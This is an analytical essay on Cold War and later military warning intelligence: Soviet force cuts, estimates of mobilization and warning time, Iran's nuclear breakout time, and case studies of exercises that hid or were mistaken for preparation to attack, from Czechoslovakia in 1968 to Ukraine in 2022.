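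By September 1989 analysts could compare the promises with what had happened. An October 1989 memorandum, since released by the CIA, concluded that the withdrawal was real. About half of the tanks and three of the six tank divisions that Moscow had promised to withdraw had left Eastern Europe. Four of the eight air assault units had also left, but only two of the seven river-crossing units had, and some of the crossing equipment had apparently gone to units that were staying in East Germany.

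The tanks were a good test of Soviet statements. In January Marshal Akhromeyev said that all 5,000 from Eastern Europe would be destroyed. Soviet officials gave more than a dozen accounts of the tanks' future over about six months, and by July the defense minister said that some were going to units inside the Soviet Union. The American analysts found that the tanks leaving Eastern Europe were not being destroyed, and that many were replacing older models in Soviet depots and reserve units. Soviet spokesmen had also said that the six divisions would leave whole, but most of the artillery and infantry from the two that had left East Germany seemed to have stayed behind to fill out other divisions.

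According to the October memorandum, these discrepancies arose because Gorbachev had imposed the cuts from above and then let the General Staff reorganize what was left. This explanation is more convincing than bad faith, which an analyst could also have inferred from the discrepancies. Most of what the generals did made military sense, and the analysts would have expected it if Soviet spokesmen had not promised more. The restructured divisions would have more infantry and guns, but these could not fully make up for the loss of half the tanks.

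Air forces were harder to judge, and an observer who watched only East Germany would have been too reassured. The mix of aircraft there shifted from ground attack toward fighters, as a defensive doctrine would suggest. But according to a November 1989 memorandum, the mix across the whole region facing NATO's center was moving further toward ground attack. Half of the light bombers that had been based in the forward area had moved only as far as the western Soviet Union and could have returned quickly.

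The agencies had become much more confident by April 1990, when the National Intelligence Council issued *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990), the source of the comparison between the new tank and motorized rifle divisions. Most motorized rifle divisions in Eastern Europe were losing 105 tanks each, about 40% of their total. Because of the cuts, tanks would supply less than 40% of the offensive strength of the Soviet force in East Germany in 1991, instead of more than half. The analysts had already lengthened their estimates of warning time in September 1989, and they now thought the Pact had virtually lost the ability to attack NATO without reinforcements.

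They called the cuts, together with Soviet proposals for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, "convincing indicators" that Moscow meant to reduce its military burden, but said only that the evidence was "consistent with a movement toward a defensive doctrine". Later in the memorandum they went further, describing the treaty proposal as one of the most convincing signs so far that the doctrine was becoming defensive.

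The treaty proposal deserved this weight. The 1988 cuts were unilateral, and the Soviet Union was not formally obliged to finish them. Tanks in storage could return to the front, as could aircraft on bases a few hundred kilometers away. The treaty would set equal limits for the two alliances between the Atlantic and the Urals, so the Pact would have to give up far more than NATO. The analysts judged that if both sides then destroyed the surplus equipment, Soviet planners would consider a deep offensive impossible even after mobilizing all their remaining forces in that area. A leadership that hoped to attack later would have found such a treaty much harder to accept than moving tanks it could later send back.

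Only some of the change between March 1989 and April 1990 was evidence about Soviet aims. Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, whose armies had supplied nearly half of the Pact's first wave in Central Europe. Moscow had also agreed to remove all its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991, which raised the number of departing divisions to at least 11. The analysts concluded that the Pact was no longer a significant offensive threat, a conclusion that would have held even if Soviet leaders had badly wanted to attack. They gave the political upheaval even more weight than Gorbachev's original cuts.

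### Economic strain or a change of aims

The American agencies thought economics was the main reason for the cuts. Soviet growth had been slowing for a decade when Gorbachev took office, and four years of his reforms had not revived it. After the speech he announced that defense spending would fall by 14.2% and arms production by 19.5% over two years. The analysts did not think propaganda could be the whole explanation, because withdrawing the six divisions alone would have been enough for that purpose.

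A government that gives up its plans for an offensive because it cannot afford them has changed its intentions, but it may change them back when it is richer. The explanations therefore differ mainly in what they imply the Soviet Union would do next, and an observer can look for evidence that one explanation predicts and another does not.

The Soviet cuts included assault-crossing battalions, which are a tiny part of a defense budget. A leadership interested only in savings would have cut whatever cost the most, so their inclusion suggests that saving money was not the only purpose. But it does not show that the Soviet Union had become benign, since a leadership trying to weaken NATO's resolve, as the DIA suspected, would also have removed the units that NATO feared most.

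The reorganization of the remaining divisions is weaker evidence than it looks. Since the late 1970s Soviet officers had watched NATO acquire large numbers of cheap antitank weapons, and they expected a slow fight through one defensive line after another, so they already had reason to want more infantry and artillery at the front, with the tanks behind. The General Staff might have made some of these changes under any leader, although it had planned to keep expanding its tank forces before Gorbachev stopped it.

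The size of the cuts is also weak evidence of aims. Khrushchev announced in January 1960 that he would reduce the armed forces by 1.2 million, more than twice Gorbachev's figure. But he was relying more on nuclear missiles, and he kept threatening the West over Berlin. He suspended the reduction in 1961.

The best evidence of Soviet intentions came in 1989, from restraint that saving money did not require. In his December 1988 speech, Gorbachev had called freedom of choice a universal principle without exceptions, but he could have said this whatever his intentions. When East Europeans began to remove their communist governments the next year, the Soviet Union still had more than half a million troops in the region, and it had used force to keep such governments in power in 1956 and 1968. This time the troops stayed in their barracks. Economic need explains part of this, since a crackdown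 would have ended any hope of Western loans and trade. But the Soviet Union was giving up its allies and the ground from which it would have launched any attack on NATO, and a leadership that still hoped to dominate Europe would have been very reluctant to lose either. Rosato is less persuaded, and holds that American leaders remained unsure of Soviet intentions even then.

The difference matters more the further ahead an observer has to plan. Why the Soviet tanks had left hardly mattered to a NATO commander deciding how many troops to keep on alert in 1990, but it mattered a lot to a government deciding whether to close tank factories. Scowcroft considered Gorbachev potentially more dangerous than his predecessors because he feared that Gorbachev's reforms would succeed and produce a stronger competitor. The DIA expected the old military policy to return if Gorbachev failed. Both were forecasting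 what would happen when Moscow's circumstances changed, and the cuts alone could not show whether either forecast was right.

A government unsure whether a rival's change of posture will last can reduce its risk by asking for steps that would take years to undo. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty on conventional forces in November 1990, with inspections and equal limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft. The Soviet economy never recovered, and the state dissolved in December 1991, so nobody found out whether a richer Soviet Union would have rearmed.

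## Measuring warning time

The Soviet withdrawals meant that an attack on NATO would take longer to prepare, whatever Gorbachev's motives were. A force's mobilization latency is the time it needs to move from its peacetime state to readiness for a given operation. Analysts can estimate it for a tank army, a uranium enrichment plant, or an AI program that might turn from commercial to military work. Warning time is shorter, because it starts only when an observer recognizes that a rival is preparing to attack.

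A state whose forces need weeks to prepare cannot attack suddenly. The Soviet Union kept more than half of its divisions "not ready" in peacetime, according to the CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984). A long preparation time is fairly good evidence against a plan for surprise attack, but weak evidence about long-run aims, because a state that planned to mobilize before attacking would also want to avoid the expense of a fully manned army.

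Latency also depends on the operation. A state that has given up the ability to invade suddenly may still be able to seize a border town overnight. In the same estimate, the analysts thought a few Soviet divisions near the German border could attack within about 24 hours of an order, though they saw little chance that Moscow would start a war that way.

### The calculation

Warning is useful only if the defender can do something with it. A simple formula gives the time left for that:

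*usable warning = attacker's preparation time − time to detect the preparations − time to decide on a response*

The defender then compares the result with the time its own forces need to mobilize. Suppose the attacker needs 14 days to prepare, the defender's analysts need 4 days to recognize the preparations, and its ministers need 3 days to act. That leaves 7 days. If the defender needs 10 days to mobilize, the attack comes 3 days before its forces are ready.

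If the attacker needs 45 days, the same defender has 38 days of usable warning, 28 more than it needs. Its analysts could take 32 days instead of 4 to recognize the preparations, and the army would still be ready on time. A long preparation time lets a government wait for better evidence before it does something expensive or provocative. In the 14-day case, the defender would have to order mobilization on day 4, when its analysts have only just noticed the preparations.

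A defender with too little warning time to mobilize can buy better surveillance, agree in advance on who may order mobilization, or keep more of its army ready all year. It can also try to lengthen the attacker's preparation time, for example through a treaty that moves forces back from the border.

### American estimates from 1973 to 1989

For most of the Cold War, American analysts worried about how long the Warsaw Pact would need to prepare for an attack. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Forces for Operations Against NATO* (1973) put the buildup for a large offensive at about three days, while the DIA thought it might take up to a week. The offensive would use the roughly 60 divisions already in Eastern Europe, 33 of which needed no mobilization. Raising the total to about 90 divisions would take 21 days. The 21-day estimate assumed nearly ideal conditions, in which the Pact moved at full speed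 without trying to hide anything and neither civilian traffic nor NATO interfered.

Nobody had seen the Pact mobilize fully, so the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Mobilization Plans and the Transition to a War Footing* (1974) relied on documents, defectors and exercises. It concluded that the Pact could assemble most of its forces within about three days, although units in the Soviet Union would then have to travel to the front. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had been a partial test. Most units apparently mobilized within a day or two, but one former Soviet soldier said his regiment took a week because of confusion over issuing weapons and equipment. The invasion also followed four months of tension, so it revealed little about how fast the whole system could mobilize without such a lead-up.

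Neither paper allowed any time for training. Pact planners meant to send units into battle on schedule regardless of their quality, and the analysts counted a division as available once it had its soldiers and equipment. Some of those soldiers would have been reservists who had last served 20 or 30 years earlier.

The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (1978), a National Intelligence Estimate, replaced the single short figure with separate figures for attacks of different sizes, measured in fronts (wartime groups of several armies with their own aircraft). An attack with two fronts, or about 40 divisions, would take at least four days to prepare. Three fronts would take eight days and five fronts about two weeks. The intelligence agencies were confident of detecting the final preparations within about a day, so they expected NATO to have about 3, 7 or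 12 days of warning. These figures don't subtract the time governments would need to decide, so they are longer than usable warning in the formula.

The agencies disagreed about which attack to expect. Army intelligence thought the likeliest time was between the fourth and the eighth day, when by its calculation the balance of forces would most favor the Pact. All the other agencies expected Soviet commanders to take at least eight days to prepare, because they would choose superior numbers over surprise if they could not have both. The analysts were working from the same data. Choosing the relevant preparation time requires a judgment about what the rival's commanders prefer, as well as what their forces can do.

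The 1984 estimate gave two figures for each attack, a minimum and a more realistic time that allowed for accidents, confusion and bad weather. For three fronts, the minimum was 8 to 9 days and the more realistic time was 10 to 12 days. These figures still excluded training. The weakest units would need about 30 days of training to attack with minimal competence, plus the time to reach the front. The CIA and the other agencies admitted that their traditional figures rested on an "artificial construct", a crash mobilization from an ordinary peacetime day. They thought a real war would follow a long crisis, during which the Pact would already have raised its readiness.

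In September 1989 the agencies added training to their main estimate. They now thought the Pact would most likely attack with five or six fronts, four of them in the first wave, and would need 28 to 35 days to prepare. They expected preparation to take 40 to 50 days once the Soviet Union and its allies had finished their announced cuts.

| **Estimate** | **Three fronts, or about 60 divisions** | **Five or six fronts, or about 90 divisions** |
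|---|---|---|
| **1973, no training** | About 3 days | 21 days |
| **1978, no training** | 8 days | About 14 days |
| **1984, no training** | 8 to 12 days | 15 to 21 days |
| **1989 before the cuts, no training** | 7 to 14 days | 14 to 21 days |
| **1989 before the cuts, with training** | 14 to 21 days | 28 to 35 days |
| **1989 after the cuts, no training** | 9 to 16 days | 18 to 25 days |
| **1989 after the cuts, with training** | 35 to 45 days | 40 to 50 days |

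The attacks are only roughly comparable from year to year, but the right-hand column shows how much the estimated preparation time depended on what the analysts counted. When they left out training, the estimate for the largest attack hardly changed in 16 years. Counting training added two weeks, and Gorbachev's cuts added another 12 to 15 days. Soviet restraint therefore accounts for only about half the difference between the 1984 figure and the final one.

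The cuts made so much difference because they removed tanks and ready divisions from the front. Soviet planners would have had to replace them with low-strength divisions from the western Soviet Union, which needed the most training. Without that training, the cuts would have delayed the largest attack by only about four days. The agencies could not rule out that Soviet leaders would skip the training in an emergency, though they expected the leaders to consider this very risky.

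The CIA has since released the key judgments of the September 1989 estimate, which give three reasons why warning times had grown since 1984 even before the cuts. Soviet planners had come to rate NATO's forces more highly, American analysts understood better how the Soviet Union would go to war, and Soviet readiness in peacetime had changed. The National Intelligence Council explained in April 1990 that the Soviet army had accepted lower readiness in exchange for greater strength once fully mobilized. Its forces in Central Europe were 170,000 soldiers short of their wartime strength and would have needed two to three weeks to prepare an offensive. An observer who watched only the army's size would have missed this drop in readiness, which gave NATO more time.

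Warning time also depended on NATO's own strength. The better its defenses, the larger and better trained an attacking force had to be, and the longer the Pact would need to prepare one. The analysts warned that if NATO cut its forces unilaterally, the Pact might decide it could attack with less preparation. Governments that used longer warning as a reason to disband their own divisions could therefore have lost some of that warning.

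The April 1990 memorandum gives 40 to 50 days as both the Pact's preparation time and NATO's warning time. The two are equal only if analysts detect the preparations as soon as they begin. A detection delay of a day or two would have reduced the warning time little, but a cabinet that took two weeks to decide whether to mobilize would have used up about a third of it.

### How the measure misleads

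The time to decide is the hardest term in the formula to estimate. The 1978 estimators conceded that the activity behind their first warning would probably also fit aims other than an attack on NATO, such as preparing to defend the Pact, strengthening its position in negotiations, or preparing to act elsewhere. In 1984 the agencies expected to agree fairly quickly on what Pact forces were doing but perhaps only very late on why. They wrote that hostile intent "might become apparent only in the act of war itself".

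Ministers would have had good reasons to hesitate. Calling up reservists disrupts the economy, and the rival may take it for preparation to attack. The CIA described the American warning system as trading certainty for time, because it passes on early and ambiguous evidence while less disruptive responses are still available. A government that insists on proof takes longer to decide and has less usable warning, but one that acts on every early report will mobilize several times when no attack is planned.

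An attacker can also do much of the preparation in advance, by bringing units up to strength a few at a time over several months or by starting under cover of exercises. The agencies thought in 1978 that such a gradual buildup would shorten the final preparations by perhaps a day or more, and that the last steps would still be noticeable. By 1984 the Soviet Union had stored so much ammunition and fuel in East Germany that a buildup of supplies, once a key indicator, would probably give little warning.

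Reductions can mislead in a similar way because, as the CIA pointed out in 1974, withdrawn divisions can mobilize and return. The 1989 estimate noted that after a treaty Moscow could spend its savings on keeping the remaining units fully manned, then launch attacks for limited objectives with no more warning than before.

Long preparation times can even make a crisis more dangerous, as they did in July 1914. Because Russia had great distances to cover and relatively few railways, it needed weeks longer than Germany to assemble its army. This ruled out a sudden Russian invasion, but it also meant that Russian leaders who feared a war had to start preparing early. After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, they considered mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary. Their generals objected that this would disrupt the plans for full mobilization, and on July 30 the tsar ordered full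 mobilization.

The Russian army could have mobilized and then waited behind its border while diplomats talked. Germany could not wait as long under its Schlieffen Plan, because every day of Russian preparation reduced Germany's chance of beating France first. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilizing, so German mobilization led almost directly to war. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and invaded Belgium on August 4. Historians dispute how far the timetables drove these decisions, since some German leaders already thought that war with Russia would be better sooner than later. But the timetables gave those leaders a strong argument for war and left little time for negotiation.

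The defender in the 14-day example would be under similar pressure. To be ready in time, it would have to mobilize three days before its ministers would normally decide, and the rival would see it do so. If the rival were also three days short, each side would have reason to move at the first alarming rumor. This pressure disappears when both sides have more usable warning than they need to mobilize, so longer preparation times are most reassuring when both sides have them and neither has a plan like Germany's.

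High readiness is also an ambiguous sign in peacetime. American analysts traced the Soviet emphasis on it largely to the Second World War, when the country suffered enormous losses because it was unprepared in 1941. A state with that history will keep its forces ready whether or not it wants more territory, and will raise their readiness further when it feels threatened. An alert shows that an attack could come sooner, which may justify precautions, but it barely changes the odds that the rival wants to attack.

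### Breakout time and Iran

Diplomats negotiating with Iran used the same kind of measure, breakout time, which is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to keep only a small stock of low-enriched uranium. The Obama administration said the limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, for at least ten years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would watch the declared plants closely, so other governments could expect to have most of that year to respond.

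The one-year figure covered only the production of uranium. Iran would have needed more time to build a working weapon and fit it to a missile. But the calculation covered only plants that the inspectors knew about, and a secret plant might have used up most of the warning time before anyone found it. Breakout time also could not show whether Iran wanted a bomb. Accepting the limits was some evidence that it did not plan to make one soon, but a patient government might have accepted them in return for sanctions relief and waited for them to expire.

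After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran shortened its breakout time by exceeding the limits from July 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) calculated that by early 2025 Iran could have turned its stock of uranium enriched to 60% into 174 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in three weeks, enough for seven weapons at 25 kilograms each.

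Analysts who knew how short Iran's breakout time had become still disagreed about its intentions. In 2025 American intelligence agencies publicly judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. The Institute for Science and International Security believed that work on a weapon was advancing out of inspectors' sight. A breakout time of a few weeks fits either view, because a government may want the option of a bomb as a deterrent or a bargaining chip without having decided to build one.

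Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that in November the IAEA's board urged Iran to cooperate fully with inspectors and account for its enriched uranium, and that Iran responded by canceling an agreement on how inspections would resume. By February 2026 the agency could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or how much it still had at the bombed sites, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). All Israel News reported, while negotiations were under way, that the IAEA's most recent estimate of the stockpile was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that this could be enough for as many as ten weapons if enriched further. The bombing probably lengthened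 the time Iran would need to produce weapons-grade uranium. But without inspectors, other governments would also take longer to notice that Iran was producing it, so their usable warning time may be shorter than before the attack.

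## Telling an exercise from preparation for attack

An attacker can use up much of a defender's warning time by preparing in full view and calling the preparations training. A large exercise gives an army a legitimate reason to move divisions to a border, call up reservists and test its communications, steps it would also take before a war. Armies hold such exercises every year and rarely attack afterward, so observers get used to them.

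Suppose that one in 100 large exercises near a tense border is cover for an attack. Observers then learn that the troops have received live ammunition, which they think is 20 times as likely before an attack as in ordinary training. The probability of attack rises only to about 17%. A second, independent sign that is 10 times as likely before an attack would raise it to about 67%. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any state that has held many harmless exercises. Each one lowers observers' initial estimate of the chance of an attack, which helps the state if it later decides to attack.

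### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party and began to loosen its control over the press and public life. Soviet leaders feared the reforms would spread. Mastny (2005), in *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?*, uses NATO and Warsaw Pact archives to show that on April 4 the Soviet leadership authorized the defense minister to start preparing an intervention in case they needed one. Three exercises followed that summer.

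Šumava, a staff and communications exercise inside Czechoslovakia, ran from June 20 to 30 with Soviet, East German, Polish and Czechoslovak troops. The CIA (1968) reported that month that the Warsaw Pact had planned it for the fall but moved it to June because of the "situation" in the country. In its scenario, 20 Western divisions attacked with up to 483 nuclear weapons, and a Soviet and Polish counteroffensive then reached eastern France by the sixth day. According to Mastny, the real purposes were to intimidate Dubček's government and to show that the Czechoslovak army could not defend the border with West Germany. The exercise also gave two East German divisions the routes they would take in an invasion.

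The CIA had expected the Soviets to send signal units into Czechoslovakia for the exercise, but no combat troops. In July its analysts believed that Soviet tanks and aircraft were still there, weeks after the exercise had formally ended. Even so, they saw the activity in May and June as mainly a show of force. The units were at peacetime strength and lacked the support for a long operation.

The Niemen exercise, held from July 23 to August 10, supplied that support. It rehearsed rear services, meaning supply and transport. The Soviet army recalled reservists and took trucks from the civilian economy across a region from Latvia to Ukraine. On July 30 Moscow announced that the exercise now included East Germany and Poland.

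American analysts found Niemen the most ominous of the three exercises because of how the Soviet army supplied its divisions. The CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia* reprints a memorandum of August 2 explaining that Soviet divisions relied on higher headquarters for most of their supplies, and that outside East Germany those supply organizations barely existed in peacetime. A division could drive a long way without them but could not fight for more than a few days. Tanks near the border were therefore enough to frighten the government in Prague, but occupying the country against resistance would take a working supply system. The Soviet Union had never called up so many reservists and vehicles in peacetime, and doing so only to bluff would have been expensive.

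Skyshield, an air defense exercise over the western Soviet Union, ran from August 11 to 20. It let Moscow put fighter and radar crews on alert against outside interference without having to explain why.

The analysts concluded on August 2 that the Soviet high command had "completed military preparations sufficient for intervening" if the political leaders thought it necessary. The crisis then seemed to end. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders had just reached an understanding at the border town of Čierna nad Tisou, the last troops from the June exercise went home, and most of the Politburo left for the Black Sea. On the night of August 20, about 250,000 troops began invading Czechoslovakia.

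The CIA dates the Soviet decision to invade to August 18. Mastny describes a more gradual process: Soviet leaders provisionally chose mid-August in late July, agreed on August 6 to go ahead unless Prague changed course, and gave final approval on August 18. The forces were therefore ready about two weeks before the final decision, though a conditional plan existed for much of that time. No spy could have reported a final decision on August 5, because none had been made. The deployments could show that Moscow was able to invade and had committed substantial resources to being able to do so.

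Whether Moscow used the option depended on what Dubček did next and how Soviet leaders interpreted it. Williams (1998), in *Nové zdroje o sovietskom rozhodovacom procese v priebehu československej krízy 1968*, argues that a fairly united Politburo invaded because it had become convinced that Dubček was deceiving it. Just after the invasion, American analysts had guessed instead that a divided leadership had shifted toward invading. In either case the trigger was political, so an observer who watched only the troops would have missed it.

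American analysts also relaxed too early. Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades in American warning intelligence, recalls that they began to put less emphasis on the Soviet ability to invade once early August had passed quietly. Yet troops were still moving into Poland from the western Soviet Union. In *Strategic Warning*, Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with planned starting dates. Attackers delayed about 44% of them and started about 51% on schedule. If an analyst saw a 50% chance that an attack was planned for a certain day, and the day passed without one, the 44% delay rate implies that the analyst should lower that estimate only to about 31%. Fresh troops arriving at the border would raise it again.

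By August 19, 1968, Soviet forces were at their highest readiness of the Czechoslovak crisis, according to the Cryptologic Almanac's *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, a history from the American signals intelligence service. The United States did not yet have a system for turning such a finding into a formal warning. On August 20 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told President Lyndon Johnson that an emergency Politburo meeting probably meant an invasion. Johnson replied that the meeting was about the United States. Helms did not know that Johnson was about to announce arms talks with Moscow.

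### Egypt, 1973

Five years later Egypt and Syria used exercises to prepare an attack on Israel, which had held Egypt's Sinai Peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights since the 1967 war. Egypt's Tahrir 41, which began on October 1, 1973, was officially a staff exercise of about a week, much like earlier ones along the Suez Canal. Partway through, officers at headquarters replaced the training maps with the real war plan. On October 4 Egypt sent some reservists home, and it let officers apply for leave for pilgrimage. On October 6 its army crossed the canal while Syria attacked in the Golan.

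Israelis had seen similar preparations in the spring. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had raised the army's readiness at considerable expense, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely. No attack came in May, and Zeira's judgment carried more weight afterward. His reasoning may still have been wrong, because Sadat later said he had postponed the war.

Israeli military intelligence also held a fixed belief, known as the Conception, that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields and missiles that could deter Israeli attacks on its cities, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This belief came from excellent sources and had been a reasonable account of Egyptian thinking. But in late 1972 Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, settled on a smaller war, in which Egypt would seize a strip of land across the canal under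 the protection of missile batteries and force the great powers to negotiate. This plan did not require the aircraft, but Israeli analysts still expected Egypt to wait for them.

A junior Israeli intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote on October 1 and 3 that the exercise might be camouflage for an attack. His superior did not pass the papers on. On October 4 and 5 the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which a training exercise would not have required.

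The United States had unusually specific reports. Penney, in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, describes one from mid-September that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint operation and would move their forces "under the guise of training". Another, on September 29, described a Syrian plan for at least four divisions to attack on an 80-kilometer front and said brigade commanders already had their orders. But a Syrian officer told the CIA that the buildup was defensive, which was plausible because Israeli pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft on September 13 and Syria had reason to fear more. American agencies judged on October 4 that major hostilities remained unlikely. In a bulletin on the day of the attack, the CIA wrote that "a military initiative makes little sense at this critical juncture" for Egypt.

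Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, gave the usual explanation for the failure to foresee Egypt's attack in the Yom Kippur War: Americans could not take seriously the idea of starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect. Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*, disputes this with declassified British and American papers and interviews with former officials. British and American analysts understood that a limited victory would be enough for Sadat, and they warned repeatedly that he would have to fight if diplomacy failed. But almost all of them wrongly considered the Egyptian army incapable. Rezk traces this error to stereotypes about Arab culture and to the belief that Egypt had crippled itself by expelling its Soviet advisers in 1972. Israeli confidence reinforced it. When a young British colonel predicted an Egyptian attack, a general dismissed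 the idea because the Israelis said their canal defenses were impregnable.

Rezk uses a formula from the historian Avi Shlaim:

*perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent*

If analysts rate Sadat's willingness to fight at 0.9 but Egypt's chance of gaining anything at 0.1, multiplying the two gives only 0.09. This is how they could understand Sadat well and still not worry.

The American estimate of May 1973 supports Rezk. It said that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". Analysts who believed this should not have been much reassured by Egypt's weakness, but by October they were arguing that an attack would make no sense, so the usual account still fits the last few days before the war fairly well. The two explanations also overlap, because Sadat needed to cross the canal and stay there, and analysts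 who thought that impossible had a reason to doubt that he would try.

### Able Archer, 1983

The opposite mistake is to take training for preparation to attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced that Soviet intelligence would search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack by the United States. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet officers in Western capitals watched for lights in ministry windows at night, blood drives and unusual movements by officials. The list of indicators eventually grew to 292.

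Many of these had a likelihood ratio close to 1, since officials work late for many reasons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent in alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then read these as confirmation of its fears.

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO staffs practiced the procedures for requesting and authorizing the use of nuclear weapons in a yearly exercise called Able Archer. That year they tried new message formats and longer radio silences. Relations were already bad, because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise the Soviet Union raised the alert of some air units in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence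 officer in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising NATO's alert in response.

Accounts differ on how much Able Archer alarmed Moscow. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had seen no real danger of imminent war and that much of their talk of war was propaganda against the new missiles. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board decided that some of the fear had probably been genuine and that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, from Eastern bloc archives, that Soviet officers had followed the exercise closely and knew what it was. Marshal Akhromeyev, then a senior officer of the General Staff, later could not remember it.

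The evidence that Able Archer nearly led to war is rather thin. The Soviet alert shows that commanders took precautions, which they might have done even if they thought an attack very unlikely, because one would be disastrous. They also knew from Czechoslovakia in 1968 how well an exercise could hide an invasion. But Soviet observers had good evidence against an attack. Able Archer consisted of paperwork and radio messages, and NATO was not calling up reservists or evacuating cities.

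### Russia and Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

In March and April 2021 Russia moved tens of thousands of additional troops toward Ukraine and called this a readiness check. The defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced on April 22 that they would go home. One army from Siberia left its heavy equipment near Voronezh, in southwestern Russia, supposedly for use in the Zapad exercise in September. Soldiers can return by train in a few days, so leaving the equipment there reduced the time Russia would need to prepare an attack.

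After Zapad, the buildup resumed without any exercise large enough to explain it. In December American officials said Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In January units from Russia's far east began arriving in Belarus for Union Resolve, an exercise scheduled for February 10 to 20 with the stated purpose of practicing how to repel an attack. On February 15 the Russian defense ministry announced that some units near Ukraine were returning to base. On February 20 Belarus announced that the joint activity would continue. Four days later Russian troops drove from Belarus toward Kyiv.

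Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British intelligence predicted a large invasion. Estonia's foreign intelligence service expected a limited attack that avoided big cities. French and German officials doubted that Russia would invade, and Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the war began. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, warned in November 2021 of an attack early in 2022, but President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly played down the danger until shortly before the invasion.

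All these governments could see the troops, since anyone could buy commercial satellite photographs of them. One difference was that Washington and London had secret evidence about Russian plans. They said they had learned of a scheme to install a pro-Russian government in Kyiv, lists of Ukrainians to kill or arrest, and a staged video that would provide a pretext. This evidence pointed to conquest, whereas the troops alone could have been there to extract concessions. But the two governments often shared their conclusions without the underlying reports, to protect their sources. Allies who remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had reason to be wary.

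Analysts also differed over what a sensible Russian leader would do. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defense staff, said in March 2022 that the French services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. A force of fewer than 200,000 was also small for occupying a country of about 40 million people. The French were right about how much the war would harm Russia, but they wrongly inferred that it would not invade. The CIA had made much the same mistake when it judged that war made little sense for Egypt.

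American analysts made the opposite error and overrated the Russian army. Many expected Kyiv to fall within days, which made an invasion look like a more reasonable choice than it was. By Shlaim's formula, this error raised the perceived threat, just as underrating the Egyptian army had lowered it. It may have contributed to the correct American forecast, although the secret evidence about plans probably mattered more.

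Analysts also had trouble establishing when Vladimir Putin decided to invade Ukraine. William Burns, the CIA's director, returned from Moscow in November 2021 thinking that Putin was close to deciding but might not have done so yet. President Joe Biden did not say he was convinced that Putin had decided until February 18, 2022. Many Russian soldiers believed until the last day or two that they were on an exercise, so a spy in one of their battalions could have reported in good faith that there would be no war.

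### Signs that separated preparation from training

The signs below appeared in these four cases. Several of them can also come from a state that fears an attack.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Could training explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Mobilizing real supply, transport and medical services** | Niemen in 1968; field hospitals and blood supplies near Ukraine in 2022 | Partly, but staffs usually simulate most of this to save money |
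| **Troops or equipment staying after the exercise** | Czechoslovakia in 1968; Voronezh in 2021; Belarus in 2022 | Poorly, though a state may stay to apply pressure |
| **More forces than the announced exercise needs** | Šumava in 1968; Belarus in 2022 | Poorly |
| **Field commanders holding orders for real targets** | Syria in September 1973 | Hardly, but the orders may be for a contingency |
| **Moving civilians out of danger** | Soviet families in Egypt and Syria in 1973 | No, but fear of being attacked could |
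| **Markings that tell vehicles apart from the enemy's** | White crosses in 1968; the letter Z in 2022 | Partly, since exercises also mark opposing sides |
| **Radio silence** | Central Europe in August 1968; Able Archer in 1983 | Easily |

Vehicle markings for an invasion tend to appear late. In 1968 an American satellite photographed white crosses on Soviet vehicles, but the film did not reach analysts until after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In 2022 the Z on Russian vehicles became widely visible only a few days before troops crossed into Ukraine. Supply services take weeks to mobilize, so their mobilization gives earlier warning.

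Observers can also compare an exercise with earlier versions of it. If an army has held the same exercise every September for ten years with 12,000 troops and no field hospitals, a February version with 30,000 troops and several hospitals needs another explanation. This comparison would have helped less with Egypt, which had deliberately made it routine to hold large exercises by the canal.

### The Stockholm and Vienna rules

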